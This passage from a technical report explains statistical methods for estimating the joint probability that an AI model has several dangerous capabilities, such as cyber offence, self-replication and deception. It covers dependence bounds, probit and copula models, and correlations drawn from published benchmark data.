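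Ferson and colleagues apply the method to a standard engineering example, the risk that a pressure tank ruptures while a pump is filling it. If all the component failures are independent, the probability is about 35 in a million per use. With no assumptions about dependence, it is between 30 and 140 in a million. They then add some plausible assumptions, for example that two of the relays always fail together and that the pressure switch has a weak, known correlation with certain other parts. The range shrinks to almost a single value, again about 35 in a million. When they remove only the assumption about the pressure switch, the range widens to between 35 and 135 in a million, so nearly all the uncertainty came from how that switch's failures relate to those of the other parts.

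They conclude that analysts should assume nothing about dependence by default, instead of assuming independence. The resulting range can be too wide to use, depending on the probability at which a developer would act. With a range of 0 to 0.10, a developer who would act on a joint probability of 0.01 can't decide whether to act, but one who would act only above 0.15 can decide not to. When the range is too wide, analysts need evidence about the capabilities to narrow it, since assuming independence would only hide how little they know about the dependence.

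Mixed assumptions can show which evidence would help most. In the running example, with the original marginals, suppose the assessor is sure that cyber offence and replication are positively dependent but knows nothing about how either relates to deception. The probability of both cyber offence and replication is then between 0.06 and 0.20, but the range for all three capabilities is still 0 to 0.10. If the assessor could also show that deception is independent of whether the model has both of the other capabilities, the range for all three would be 0.006 to 0.02. To lower the upper bound, the assessor needs evidence about how deception relates to the other two, not more evidence that cyber offence and replication occur together.

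## Computing a joint probability from marginals and correlations

For two events, the marginals and one measure of how strongly the events are related determine the joint probability exactly. For three or more, the marginals and the correlation of every pair don't determine it, so the assessor also needs a dependence model, a set of assumptions that turns marginals and correlations into a probability for every combination of events. The calculations below take the correlations as given, although estimating them is usually harder than the arithmetic.

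### Two events and the phi coefficient

For events A and B with marginal probabilities a and b,

P(A and B) = ab + phi × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

The first term is the probability under independence, and the second adds the effect of the correlation. For cyber offence (0.30) and self-replication (0.20), the square root is 0.183, so a phi coefficient of 0.5 gives a joint probability of 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.183 = 0.152. The joint probability of 0.12 in the first example implies a phi of (0.12 − 0.06) / 0.183 = 0.33.

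Kavelaars, Mulder and Kaptein (2019), in *Decision-making with multiple correlated binary outcomes in clinical trials*, describe this correlation as covering the full range from −1 to 1. That holds only while the marginals are free to vary. Once they are fixed, the Fréchet bounds limit the joint probability and therefore phi, as *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026) proves for a problem in investment risk. The running example has these limits:

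| Pair | Lowest phi | Highest phi |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence and replication | −0.33 | 0.76 |
| Cyber offence and deception | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| Replication and deception | −0.17 | 0.67 |

A phi of 0.51 is the highest possible with these marginals, and it means the model never meets the deception threshold without also meeting the cyber threshold. If the marginal for deception were 0.01 instead of 0.10, the highest possible phi with cyber offence would be 0.15. A phi of 0.15 can therefore describe a weak relation or the strongest possible one, depending on the marginals.

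Pohle and colleagues argue for this reason that phi is a poor measure of strength. Their example is a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, in which 2 of 199 vaccinated patients died, compared with 19 of 158 unvaccinated ones. The death rate was twelve times as high among the unvaccinated, but phi is only 0.23. Cole's coefficient, which divides the covariance by the largest value that the marginals allow, is 0.83. Phi can still be used to calculate a joint probability, because phi and the marginals together determine it. But it is a mistake to interpret a low phi as weak dependence, or to use the same phi for events with different marginals.

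### The multivariate probit model

The multivariate probit model assumes that each yes-or-no event has an underlying continuous score and occurs when that score passes a cut-off. The scores follow a joint normal distribution. Anceschi, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Conjugacy in Probit, Tobit, Multinomial Probit and Extensions*, describe it as a normal model for several continuous outcomes in which the analyst sees only whether each outcome is above zero. When the probabilities are credences about one AI model, the scores are a device for describing how the assessor's uncertainties about the different capabilities are correlated, rather than test scores.

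The calculation has three steps.

**Cut-offs.** Each score is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let N(x) be the probability that a score is below x, and N⁻¹ its inverse (both are standard spreadsheet functions). An event with marginal probability p occurs when its score exceeds the cut-off t = N⁻¹(1 − p), so less likely capabilities have higher cut-offs. In the running example, the cut-offs are 0.524 for cyber offence, 0.842 for replication and 1.282 for deception.

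**Correlation matrix.** The assessor chooses a correlation for each pair of scores, called the latent or tetrachoric correlation. K capabilities require K(K − 1)/2 of these, which is 3 for three capabilities and 21 for seven. The assessor can't choose them all freely. If cyber offence and replication each have a latent correlation of 0.8 with deception, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.28, because two scores that both closely follow a third can't be unrelated. Filling in the matrix one pair at a time can easily produce an impossible matrix, which software can detect by checking for negative eigenvalues.

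**Integral.** The joint probability is the share of the normal distribution in which every score is above its cut-off:

P(all K) = ∫ from t₁ to ∞ … ∫ from t_K to ∞ of n(z₁, …, z_K; R) dz₁ … dz_K

Here n is the density of the multivariate normal distribution with correlation matrix R.

For two events, statistical software evaluates the integral directly. The joint probability rises with the latent correlation at a rate equal to the height of the normal density at the two cut-offs (Bravo and Canale, 2019, *Pairwise likelihood inference for the multivariate ordered probit model*). Since this density is always positive, a higher latent correlation always means a higher joint probability, and each joint probability matches exactly one latent correlation. A latent correlation of −1 gives the lower Fréchet bound and 1 gives the upper bound, whatever the marginals are. The joint probability of 0.12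 for cyber offence and replication corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.54.

For three or more events, the integral usually has to be approximated. The obvious way is to draw many sets of scores at random and count the sets in which every score passes its threshold. If the true joint probability is 0.039, 10,000 draws produce about 390 such sets and a standard error of 0.002, which is good enough. The method is less precise for small probabilities. At 0.0009, the same number of draws produces only about nine such sets, and the standard error is about a third of the probability being estimated.

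The GHK algorithm, named after Geweke, Hajivassiliou and Keane, wastes fewer draws because it samples only scores that pass. Suppose all three latent correlations are 0.5. One round of the algorithm might go as follows:

1. The cyber score passes with probability 0.30. Draw a score at random from the part of the normal curve above 0.524, for example 1.0.
2. Given a cyber score of 1.0, the replication score has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.866, so it passes its cut-off with probability 0.347. Draw a passing score, for example 1.4.
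3. Given those two scores, the deception score has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.816, so it passes with probability 0.278.
4. Multiply the three probabilities: 0.30 × 0.347 × 0.278 = 0.029.

The product varies from round to round, and the average over many rounds approaches the true value of 0.039. The steps follow the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities, each of which is computed from the normal distribution. *Computation of Gaussian orthant probabilities in high dimension* (2014) classifies the algorithm as importance sampling, a family of methods that draw samples from a convenient distribution and weight them to correct for its difference from the target distribution.

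Accuracy isn't a concern at this scale. *On the estimation of normal copula discrete regression models* (2013) tested a closely related method by Genz and Bretz on problems with 5, 10 and 20 equally correlated variables, and its results agreed with an accurate reference calculation to three or four decimal places. Computing time matters more when an analyst fits the model to data, because the software must recalculate the integral many times for every observation. Ting, Wright and Zhou (2020), in *Fast Multivariate Probit Estimation via a Two-Stage Composite Likelihood*, cite an example with three outcomes and 300 observations in which the full calculation took 27 minutes and a shortcut that used only pairs of outcomes took about ten seconds.

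### One shared factor

If all the latent correlations equal the same number r, and r isn't negative, the integral over K scores reduces to an integral over one variable. Write each score as

Z_k = √r × G + √(1 − r) × E_k

where G is a factor that all the scores share, each E_k belongs to one capability, and all of them are independent standard normal variables. Each score has variance r + (1 − r) = 1, as required. Any two scores have only the G term in common, so their correlation is r.

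If G has a known value g, only the separate parts E_k can still vary, and they are independent. The events are therefore independent given G, with probabilities

P(event k given G = g) = N((√r × g − t_k) / √(1 − r))

To get the joint probability, the assessor multiplies these together and averages the product over all values of g, weighted by the normal density n(g):

P(all K) = ∫ n(g) × N((√r × g − t₁) / √(1 − r)) × … × N((√r × g − t_K) / √(1 − r)) dg

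With r = 0.5, the running example has these conditional probabilities:

| Shared factor g | Cyber offence | Replication | Deception | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.000001 |
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The shared factor has only a 0.16 probability of being above 1, but those cases account for nearly 90% of the joint probability. The factor could represent the model's general ability or how much ability the tests missed. Depending on what the factor represents, the risk of the model having all three capabilities comes mostly from the possibility that the model is unusually strong or that the tests were unusually weak.

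A spreadsheet with about twenty rows can do this integral for a moderate r. For the running example it gives:

| Latent correlation r | Probability of all three | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.016 | 2.6 times |
| 0.3 | 0.022 | 3.7 times |
| 0.5 | 0.039 | 6.5 times |
| 0.8 | 0.075 | 12.5 times |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 15 times |
| 1 | 0.10 | 17 times |

Even a modest correlation makes a large difference to the joint probability. An assessor who believes r is between 0.2 and 0.8 can narrow the range for the joint probability from 0–0.10 to 0.016–0.075, but the upper bound is still almost five times the lower bound.

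The joint probability's position between its bounds depends on the marginals as well as the latent correlation. With the high marginals of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a latent correlation of 0.5 gives a joint probability of about 0.59, compared with 0.504 under independence and an upper bound of 0.70. With marginals of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same correlation gives 0.0009. This is about 150 times the value under independence but only 9% of the upper bound, compared with 39% in the running example.

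The capabilities can depend on the factor to different degrees. If each score has its own weight w_k on G, the latent correlation between two scores is the product of their weights. Suppose cyber offence and replication have a latent correlation of 0.8 with each other, and each has a latent correlation of 0.2 with deception. The probability of all three is then 0.026, compared with 0.030 if all three correlations equalled their average of 0.4. In this example, reporting only the average loses some information, but much less than assuming independence does.

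This model is also called a Gaussian copula in finance and statistics. A copula is a function that combines marginal distributions into a joint distribution, so an analyst can choose the marginals and the dependence separately. The Gaussian copula takes its dependence from a multivariate normal distribution. Its value at the marginals 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 equals the probit probability of all three events, so any estimate from a Gaussian copula relies on the assumptions described above.

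*Regulatory Capital Modelling for Credit Risk* (2014) calls the one-factor version the most commonly applied copula in credit risk modelling. There, the events are loan defaults and G is the state of the economy. *Estimating Default Probability and Correlation using Stan* (2024) traces this use to work by Vasicek in 1987. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) applies a Gaussian copula to language models, to describe how often several models make errors on the same inputs. The cut-offs fix each model's error rate, and the correlations describe how much the errors coincide. Those correlations are across questions, so they don't indicate whether one model is likely to have two dangerous capabilities.

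Capabilities may not be independent given the shared factor. *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (2026) contrasts this kind of independence with contagion, in which one default directly causes another. Capabilities could be related in a similar way. If a model needs hacking skill to copy itself to new servers, then two models with the same general ability but different hacking skill will also differ in their ability to replicate. A full correlation matrix can allow for this by giving hacking and replication a higher latent correlation than the shared factor implies.

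### What "a correlation of 0.5" can mean

If someone says that cyber offence and replication have "a correlation of 0.5", the joint probability depends on which correlation they mean. It is 0.115 for a latent correlation of 0.5 and 0.152 for a phi coefficient of 0.5, which corresponds here to a latent correlation of about 0.75.

The difference grows with three capabilities. When every latent correlation is 0.5, the probability of all three is 0.039, and the phi coefficients are about 0.30 for cyber offence and replication and 0.26 for the other two pairs. When every phi coefficient is 0.5, the pair probabilities rise to 0.152, 0.099 and 0.080. These are so close to their upper bounds that the probability of all three must be between 0.079 and 0.080, about twice the 0.039 from latent correlations of 0.5.

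The opposite mistake is to calculate a phi of about 0.3 from yes-or-no data and enter it in the probit model as a latent correlation. In the running example this gives 0.022 for all three, when the latent correlation that produces such a phi gives 0.039. An assessor should therefore always state which correlation a number refers to, as well as what it varies over. (The correlation between two sets of raw evaluation scores is a third quantity, and converting it to either of these takes further assumptions.)

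### Why pairs do not determine all three

With all latent correlations at 0.5, the probit model gives pair probabilities of 0.115 for cyber offence and replication, 0.065 for cyber offence and deception, and 0.051 for replication and deception. Suppose the assessor trusts these three numbers and the marginals, but not the normal distribution behind them. If x is the probability of all three, subtraction gives every other combination:

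| Capabilities the model has | Probability |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence and replication only | 0.115 − x |
| Cyber offence and deception only | 0.065 − x |
| Replication and deception only | 0.051 − x |
| Cyber offence only | 0.119 + x |
| Replication only | 0.033 + x |
| Deception only | x − 0.017 |
| None | 0.632 − x |

None of these can be negative, so x must be at least 0.017 (from the row for deception alone) and at most 0.051 (from the row for replication and deception). Any value in that range fits all the marginals and pairs. The probit model gives 0.039, but the evidence so far gives no reason to prefer that to 0.02 or 0.05.

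This range is still much narrower than the original one. With the marginals alone, x could be anywhere from 0 to 0.10, and knowing the pair probability for cyber offence and replication doesn't change that. Adding the pair probability for cyber offence and deception lowers the upper bound to 0.065. The lower bound rises above zero only when the assessor adds the last pair.

For more capabilities, the linear programming method described earlier also bounds the joint probability. Boros and Lee (2021) attribute the method to Hailperin in *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions*. Each marginal and each pair probability gives an equation, because it equals the sum of the probabilities of all combinations that include that capability or pair. One more equation makes the probabilities of all combinations add up to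 1. The bounds are sharp, meaning every value between them is possible.

With three capabilities, there are 7 equations for the 8 unknowns, which leaves one free number, the x in the table. With seven capabilities, there are 29 equations for the 128 unknowns, which leaves 99 free numbers. An assessor who knows a pair probability only roughly can replace its equation with an upper and a lower limit.

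Boros and Lee study the probability that at least one event occurs. In the running example this is 0.368 + x, where x is the probability that all three occur, so it lies between 0.38 and 0.42. The pairwise information nearly determines this probability, although it leaves a threefold range for x.

The linear program also detects estimates that contradict each other. Suppose one expert gives a probability of 0.09 for cyber offence and deception, another gives 0.08 for replication and deception, and a third gives 0.02 for cyber offence and replication. Deception has a total probability of 0.10, so the first two estimates imply that the model has all three capabilities with a probability of at least 0.07. This contradicts the third estimate, because the probability of having all three cannot exceed the probability of having cyber offence and replication. The program would report that it has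 no solution. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* notes that this consistency check is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of events grows. With seven capabilities, however, a computer can solve it immediately.

### Other dependence models

To get a single number instead of a range, the assessor has to assume something about higher-order dependence, which is whatever the marginals and pairs leave open. The choice also affects how many numbers are needed beyond the marginals:

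| Model | Three capabilities | Seven capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Probit, all correlations equal | 1 | 1 |
| Probit, one factor with separate weights | 3 | 7 |
| Probit, full correlation matrix | 3 | 21 |
| Log-linear, pairs only | 3 | 21 |
| t copula, full correlation matrix | 4 | 22 |
| A separate probability for every combination | 4 | 120 |

The last row requires no assumptions, but estimating its 120 numbers would take data on a great many models. The other rows need fewer numbers because in each we assume a pattern.

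**Log-linear models.** A log-linear model gives each combination a weight and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For three capabilities, with each y equal to 1 if the model has the capability and 0 if not, the weight is

exp(α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + α₃y₃ + ψ₁₂y₁y₂ + ψ₁₃y₁y₃ + ψ₂₃y₂y₃)

The α terms adjust how common each capability is, and the ψ terms adjust how strongly each pair of capabilities is associated. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show in *Multivariate Multinomial Logit Model with ANOVA Decomposition for Correlated Categorical Outcomes* that each ψ is the logarithm of an odds ratio. For cyber offence and replication, this ratio is the odds that an AI system can replicate if it has the cyber capability, divided by the odds if it doesn't. The statistical model rests on the assumption that this ratio is the same whether or not the system can also deceive.

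With the pair probabilities above, the odds ratio for cyber offence and replication is about 3.7 and the probability of all three capabilities is 0.041. The probit model gives 0.039 because its odds ratio depends on whether the system can deceive, at about 3.9 among systems without the deception capability and 2.7 among those with it. A system that can deceive probably has a high shared factor already, so learning that it can also hack raises the odds that it can replicate by less.

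*An analytically tractable model of neural population activity* (Macke, Opper and Bethge, 2010) reports the same pattern for neurons, which at any moment either fire or stay silent. In the probit model, three neurons fire together slightly less often than the log-linear model predicts from the pairs. Other researchers had expected shared input to have the opposite effect. The gap is small for three neurons, but in a simulated population of 100, the two models gave very different distributions for the number that fire at once.

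The log-linear model is also called a maximum-entropy model. *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* explains that entropy measures how random a distribution is, so the maximum-entropy distribution has the least structure compatible with the measured marginals and pairwise correlations. This makes it a natural default, but it isn't evidence that a particular system lacks further structure, because other distributions fit the same measurements, as *Minimum and maximum entropy distributions for binary systems* (2012) points out.

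Pairwise models have had mixed results in neuroscience. In *Spin glass models for a network of real neurons* (2009), a pairwise model of 40 neurons predicted the three-way correlations well, though it overestimated the large ones by about 7%. *When are microcircuits well-modeled by maximum entropy methods?* (2010) found that such models can fail when the neurons share an input that is usually either low or high.

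A two-peaked factor is quite plausible for AI systems. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance that a developer has found a training method that gives its model all three capabilities. Otherwise the capabilities are independent, with probabilities that keep the marginals at 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The true probability of all three is then 0.052, and the pair probabilities are 0.089, 0.063 and 0.058. The probit model fitted to these pairs gives 0.038 for all three, and the log-linear model gives 0.039. Both models match every pair probability exactly, but their estimates for all three are about a quarter too low.

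The choice of model hardly matters for the earlier table on weak elicitation, which also had a two-valued factor, but a milder one. A probit model with the same pair probabilities gives 0.0195 for all three capabilities, the same as the table. If an assessor has a specific scenario in mind, such as a training breakthrough or a failed test suite, it is better to give that scenario its own probability and calculate the joint probability with and without it than to rely on a model of pairs.

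Another option is to add a three-way term to the log-linear model, as *Impact of triplet correlations on neural population codes* (2014) does for neurons. This requires one extra number for three capabilities and 35 for seven. With three capabilities, the extra number can be set to give any value of x from 0.017 to 0.051, so it helps only if there are data on how often all three occur together.

**Heavier-tailed copulas.** Under the normal distribution, very high scores seldom coincide unless the correlation is close to 1. The t copula makes them coincide more often. One generates it by drawing correlated normal scores and dividing them all by the same random quantity, which is occasionally close to zero and then makes all the scores extreme together. *Normal variance mixtures* (2019) extends the numerical method for normal probabilities to the t copula. The t copula needs one more number,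 the degrees of freedom, and lower values make joint extremes more common.

With a latent correlation of 0.5 and 4 degrees of freedom, the results are:

| Marginals | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.10 |
| 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.000006 | 0.0009 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

The t copula's heavier tails raise the joint probability by only a tenth in the running example, but they nearly triple it when the marginals are low. Part of the increase comes from higher pair probabilities, so an assessor who knows those probabilities should match the models to them before comparing the models. A t copula also can't represent independence. With a latent correlation of 0 and marginals of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, it still gives a joint probability of 0.0003, 50 times the product of the marginals.

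In credit risk, *Dependent Defaults and Losses with Factor Copula Models* (2016) lets each event depend on the shared factor in its own way. Applied to AI, one capability could correlate strongly with general ability among the most able systems and only weakly among the rest. Such a model adds more assumptions that current evaluation data could not test.

The choice of model should depend mainly on the assessor's evidence. If the assessor has little more than a general view of how strongly dangerous capabilities go together, the probit model with one correlation is the most sensible, because a reader can see the effect of changing that number. A full correlation matrix is worth the extra work when the evidence differs between pairs of capabilities, for instance when there are good reasons to link hacking with replication but few to link either with deception.

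The log-linear model is better suited to yes-or-no results for many AI models. Kim and colleagues show that it can be fitted even when some combinations never occur in the data, as is likely for the most dangerous combinations. Its probability for an unseen combination comes entirely from the assumption about odds ratios. Fitting it can also be slow when there are many events. The 2018 review *Modeling the correlated activity of neural populations* compares four pairwise models with about the same number of parameters and ranks the log-linear one hardest to train. It suggests the thresholded normal model for users who only need to generate outcomes with given correlations.

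A t copula is most useful as a stress test when the marginals are a few percent or less. At that level, a developer who withholds models with a joint probability of 0.002 or more would withhold the model in the table under the t copula but release it under the Gaussian copula, given the same marginals and latent correlation.

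## Estimating the correlation from evaluation scores

The dependence models above all need at least one correlation as an input. The most direct way to estimate one is to test many AI models in several domains and see whether those that do well in one domain also do well in the others. Published cross-model correlations are mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, but nearly all come from general benchmarks (standard sets of problems in subjects such as mathematics, coding and science). The few figures on dangerous capabilities come from about a dozen models.

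### From scores to a correlation

The assessor picks a set of models and tests each one in every domain, with the same scaffold, token budget and number of attempts. If the tools or budget differ between models, the correlation partly reflects those differences. Missing results are also a problem, because each correlation then describes a different group of models.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *FUSE*. They tested 12 commercial models under a single protocol for chemical and biological misuse, which included multiple-choice tests in both subjects. The published accuracies give a rank correlation of 0.70 between biology and chemistry. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so the scales of the two tests don't matter. If the underlying scores are normally distributed, the rank correlation of 0.70 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.72,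 which an assessor could use as the latent correlation in the probit model.

Turning the scores into passes and fails before estimating the correlation throws away most of the information, even though threshold events are themselves yes-or-no. The table shows the same 12 models with a pass mark of 80% in biology and two different pass marks in chemistry.

| Chemistry pass mark | Pass both | Biology only | Chemistry only | Neither | Estimated latent correlation |
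|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 75% | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.05 |

With a pass mark of 70%, every model that passes biology also passes chemistry, so the "biology only" cell of the pass/fail table is empty. The passes overlap as much as the two pass rates allow, which implies a latent correlation of 1, even though the models clearly rank differently on the two tests. Analysts often correct for an empty cell by moving half a model into it. Here that lowers the estimate to 0.74, so the result depends heavily on the correction. If the pass mark is raised to 75%, the cell is no longer empty, but the estimate falls to 0.05.

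Pass/fail data give a less precise estimate of the correlation than scores do, even when there are plenty of models. For two unrelated capabilities, matching the precision of scores takes about 2.5 times as many models if half of them pass each test, and about 8.5 times as many if only a tenth do. Hardly any model has met the most worrying thresholds, and if no model has met one, the assessor can't learn from pass/fail results how it relates to the others. Scores below the threshold still show whether two capabilities rise together, although the assessor has to assume that the relation continues above it.

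Percentage scores also need care, because they bunch up near 0 and 100. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 19 reasoning tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download. In the raw scores, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. After a logit transformation, which stretches the ends of the scale, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. Kearns attributes this split to a new model that combines the transformation with a term for model size. But the split was almost the same without the size term, so the transformation probably caused it. An assessor who finds one dominant factor should check that it remains dominant after a change of scale.

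There are two more elaborate ways to get the correlation. A factor model estimates how strongly each test depends on one or more underlying abilities, and the correlation between two domains follows from those weights, as in the shared-factor model described earlier. An item-response model works with individual tasks. In its simplest form,

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. If the assessor gives each AI model separate abilities for hacking, replication and deception, the analysis can estimate the correlations between them directly from the task results. It allows for the noise in short tests, and it can include AI models that attempted different tasks. But it needs a lot of data. When most models have only a few scores, very different sets of abilities can fit equally well, and the assessor's prior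 ends up choosing between them.

### Published correlations

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, correlated model scores for every pair in a set of general benchmarks (it gives the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17). The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The 0.68 figure is probably the better guide for an assessor, since cyber offence and biology would also be in different categories. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common.

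Researchers have known about this pattern for a while. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper, reported that even many benchmarks meant to measure safety correlate highly with general capability. In the same year, Ilić and Gignac found a mean correlation of 0.73 across 591 models and twelve tests, according to Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*

Many studies report a different number, the share of variance explained by the first principal component. This component is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Its share is easy to mistake for a correlation, but it is higher. If K tests all have the same correlation r with each other, the share is

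(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

so four completely unrelated tests still give 25%, and a share of 80% from four tests means a correlation of 0.73.

In Zhu's data, which cover 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, the share is 79% and the mean rank correlation is 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the total variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. Each benchmark had a weight above 0.76 on that factor, which implies a correlation of at least 0.58 between any two benchmarks. Kearns reports a lower mean correlation of 0.64, with pairs of tasks ranging from 0.11 to 0.93.

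These results are less independent than they look. Zhu took scores from Artificial Analysis, a commercial leaderboard, and so did Haznitrama and colleagues. Kearns used the Open LLM Leaderboard, as did *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 4,000 of its entries. An error or testing practice that affects a leaderboard's scores will affect every study that relies on them.

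A single factor also misses some of the structure in the scores. Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures and preferred one with a strong general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Zhu predicted each model's score on a benchmark from its scores on the others, and three factors gave slightly better predictions than one. Three factors did better with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. These results are a reason to let the correlations in a probit model differ between pairs of capabilities when the data permit it.

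The correlations may also have weakened over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, grouped models by release date and analysed four benchmarks within each period:

| Release period | Models | Share of first component | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.90 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.73 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 0.43 |

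Krakauer thinks developers had been taking the same approach, training larger models on more data, and then began to specialise, for instance in long step-by-step reasoning. That could be right, but four models are too few to test it, as Krakauer acknowledges for the last period. The benchmarks were also getting too easy. As the best models approach full marks, the differences between them shrink, and the correlation can fall without any specialisation.

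The closest evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from Jin and colleagues, whose three measures correspond to stages of one kind of misuse. Knowledge is a model's accuracy on the biology and chemistry questions. Defence is how well it resists repeated attempts to get harmful help from it, and harm is how usable its answers are once it complies.

| Pair | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
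| Knowledge and defence | 0.56 | 0.02 to 0.88 |
| Knowledge and harm | 0.47 | −0.22 to 0.85 |
| Defence and harm | 0.33 | −0.28 to 0.78 |

None of the three correlations is statistically significant after a correction for testing several pairs. An assessor also can't use them to estimate how likely a model is to be capable of both hacking and replication, because defence is not a dangerous capability. A positive correlation between knowledge and defence means that models that know more tend to be better defended, so the combination that matters for misuse, a knowledgeable model with weak defences, would be rarer than under independence. An assessor who took 0.56 for a correlation between two dangerous capabilities would wrongly conclude that the dangerous combination is more common than under independence.

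Jin and colleagues also ran a cyber pilot on three of the 12 models. All three scored above 98% on the cyber knowledge questions, so the pilot can't show whether knowledge of biology and knowledge of hacking are correlated. None of the studies above measures how cyber offence, self-replication and deception correlate across one set of models.

### Confidence intervals and related models

The standard interval for a correlation uses Fisher's transformation. With r the observed correlation and n the number of models:

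1. Convert r to z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)). For r = 0.7, z is 0.867.
2. The standard error of z is 1 / √(n − 3). For 12 models it is 0.333, so the 95% interval for z is 0.867 ± 0.653, or 0.214 to 1.521.
3. Convert both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1), which gives 0.21 and 0.91.

So an observed correlation of 0.7 from 12 models, like the one between biology and chemistry, is compatible with anything from a weak relation to a very strong one. In the running example, latent correlations of 0.2 and 0.9 give joint probabilities of 0.016 and 0.090. With 100 models, the interval for the same observed correlation would be 0.58 to 0.79. The smallest overlap in Epoch's data is five models, and with that few, a correlation of 0.73 has an interval of about −0.43 to 0.98. The figure for any one such pair is therefore close to useless, though the median over many pairs is more reliable.

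The same formula gives reason to doubt the decline in correlation that Krakauer reports. For a single pair of benchmarks, a correlation of 0.90 from 8 models has an interval of 0.53 to 0.98, and one of 0.73 from 7 models has an interval of −0.05 to 0.96. Averaging six pairs reduces this uncertainty less than averaging six independent estimates would, because all six come from the same few models.

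One unusual model can also change the correlation a lot when the sample is small. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second of the 12 models in chemistry and eighth in biology. Excluding it raises the correlation between chemistry and biology scores from 0.70 to 0.84.

Fisher's formula assumes that the models are independent, but they usually aren't. Hardy and colleagues note that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Treating these entries as independent is called pseudo-replication. Two versions of the same base model will have similar scores in every domain, so the second adds little evidence about whether hacking and self-replication are correlated. Suppose a study reports a correlation of 0.7 from 100 entries that are near-copies of 12 base models. The formula gives an interval of 0.58 to 0.79 for 100 entries, but an accurate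 interval would be close to the 0.21 to 0.91 it gives for 12.

Zhu's 96 configurations have this problem because one base model can appear several times with different reasoning settings. The 12 models in *FUSE* have it too, since 11 of them come from three developers. An analyst can keep only one entry per base model, or calculate the interval by resampling whole model families instead of single entries. Hardy and colleagues add a term to their statistical model for each contributor to the leaderboard. None of these methods helps much with only three or four families, which are too few to estimate how much families vary.

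### What makes the correlation too high or too low

**Release dates.** Newer models tend to be better at everything, so a study covering many years will find a high correlation between almost any two tests. Epoch gives the example of a benchmark with results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models released that far apart would rank the same way on nearly any test.

An analyst can remove a straight-line trend with a partial correlation:

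r adjusted = (r − r₁ × r₂) / √((1 − r₁²) × (1 − r₂²))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two tests with the release date. If all three correlations are 0.7, the adjusted one is 0.21 / 0.51 = 0.41. The adjustments in real data have been smaller:

| Study | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | Mean correlation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Krakauer | Release date | Share of first component | 90% | 77% |
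| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Model size | Mean correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

(Krakauer's 0.82 matches the mean for a larger set of eight benchmarks. On the five benchmarks that give the 90%, the mean must have been about 0.88, so the real drop was probably larger than the first row suggests.)

The adjusted correlation is usually the right one for an assessor. The assessor knows when the developer released the model, and the marginal probabilities should already reflect that. The assessor still doesn't know whether the model is better or worse than expected for its date, or whether a surprise in one domain would come with a surprise in another. Using the raw correlation would count the general trend twice.

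If the assessor also has the model's scores from good general tests, the remaining correlation may be lower still. Krakauer tried to measure this by removing the first component from scores on five benchmarks, and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off, in which a gain in one skill comes at the expense of another, but the mean is not good evidence for one. Removing the component makes each model's remaining scores sum to roughly zero, and with five tests this produces a mean correlation of about −1/4 even if no trade-off exists.

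Correlations shrink when the models' scores are too similar. If an analyst selects models in a way that halves the spread of hacking scores, a correlation of 0.7 between hacking and replication falls to 0.44, although the relation between the two hasn't changed. Among the 12 models in *FUSE*, the three oldest (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o) are the three weakest in both biology and chemistry. Without them, the correlation between biology and chemistry drops from 0.70 to 0.30. With only nine models left, the drop could be chance, but it is what one would expect from a narrower range of scores.

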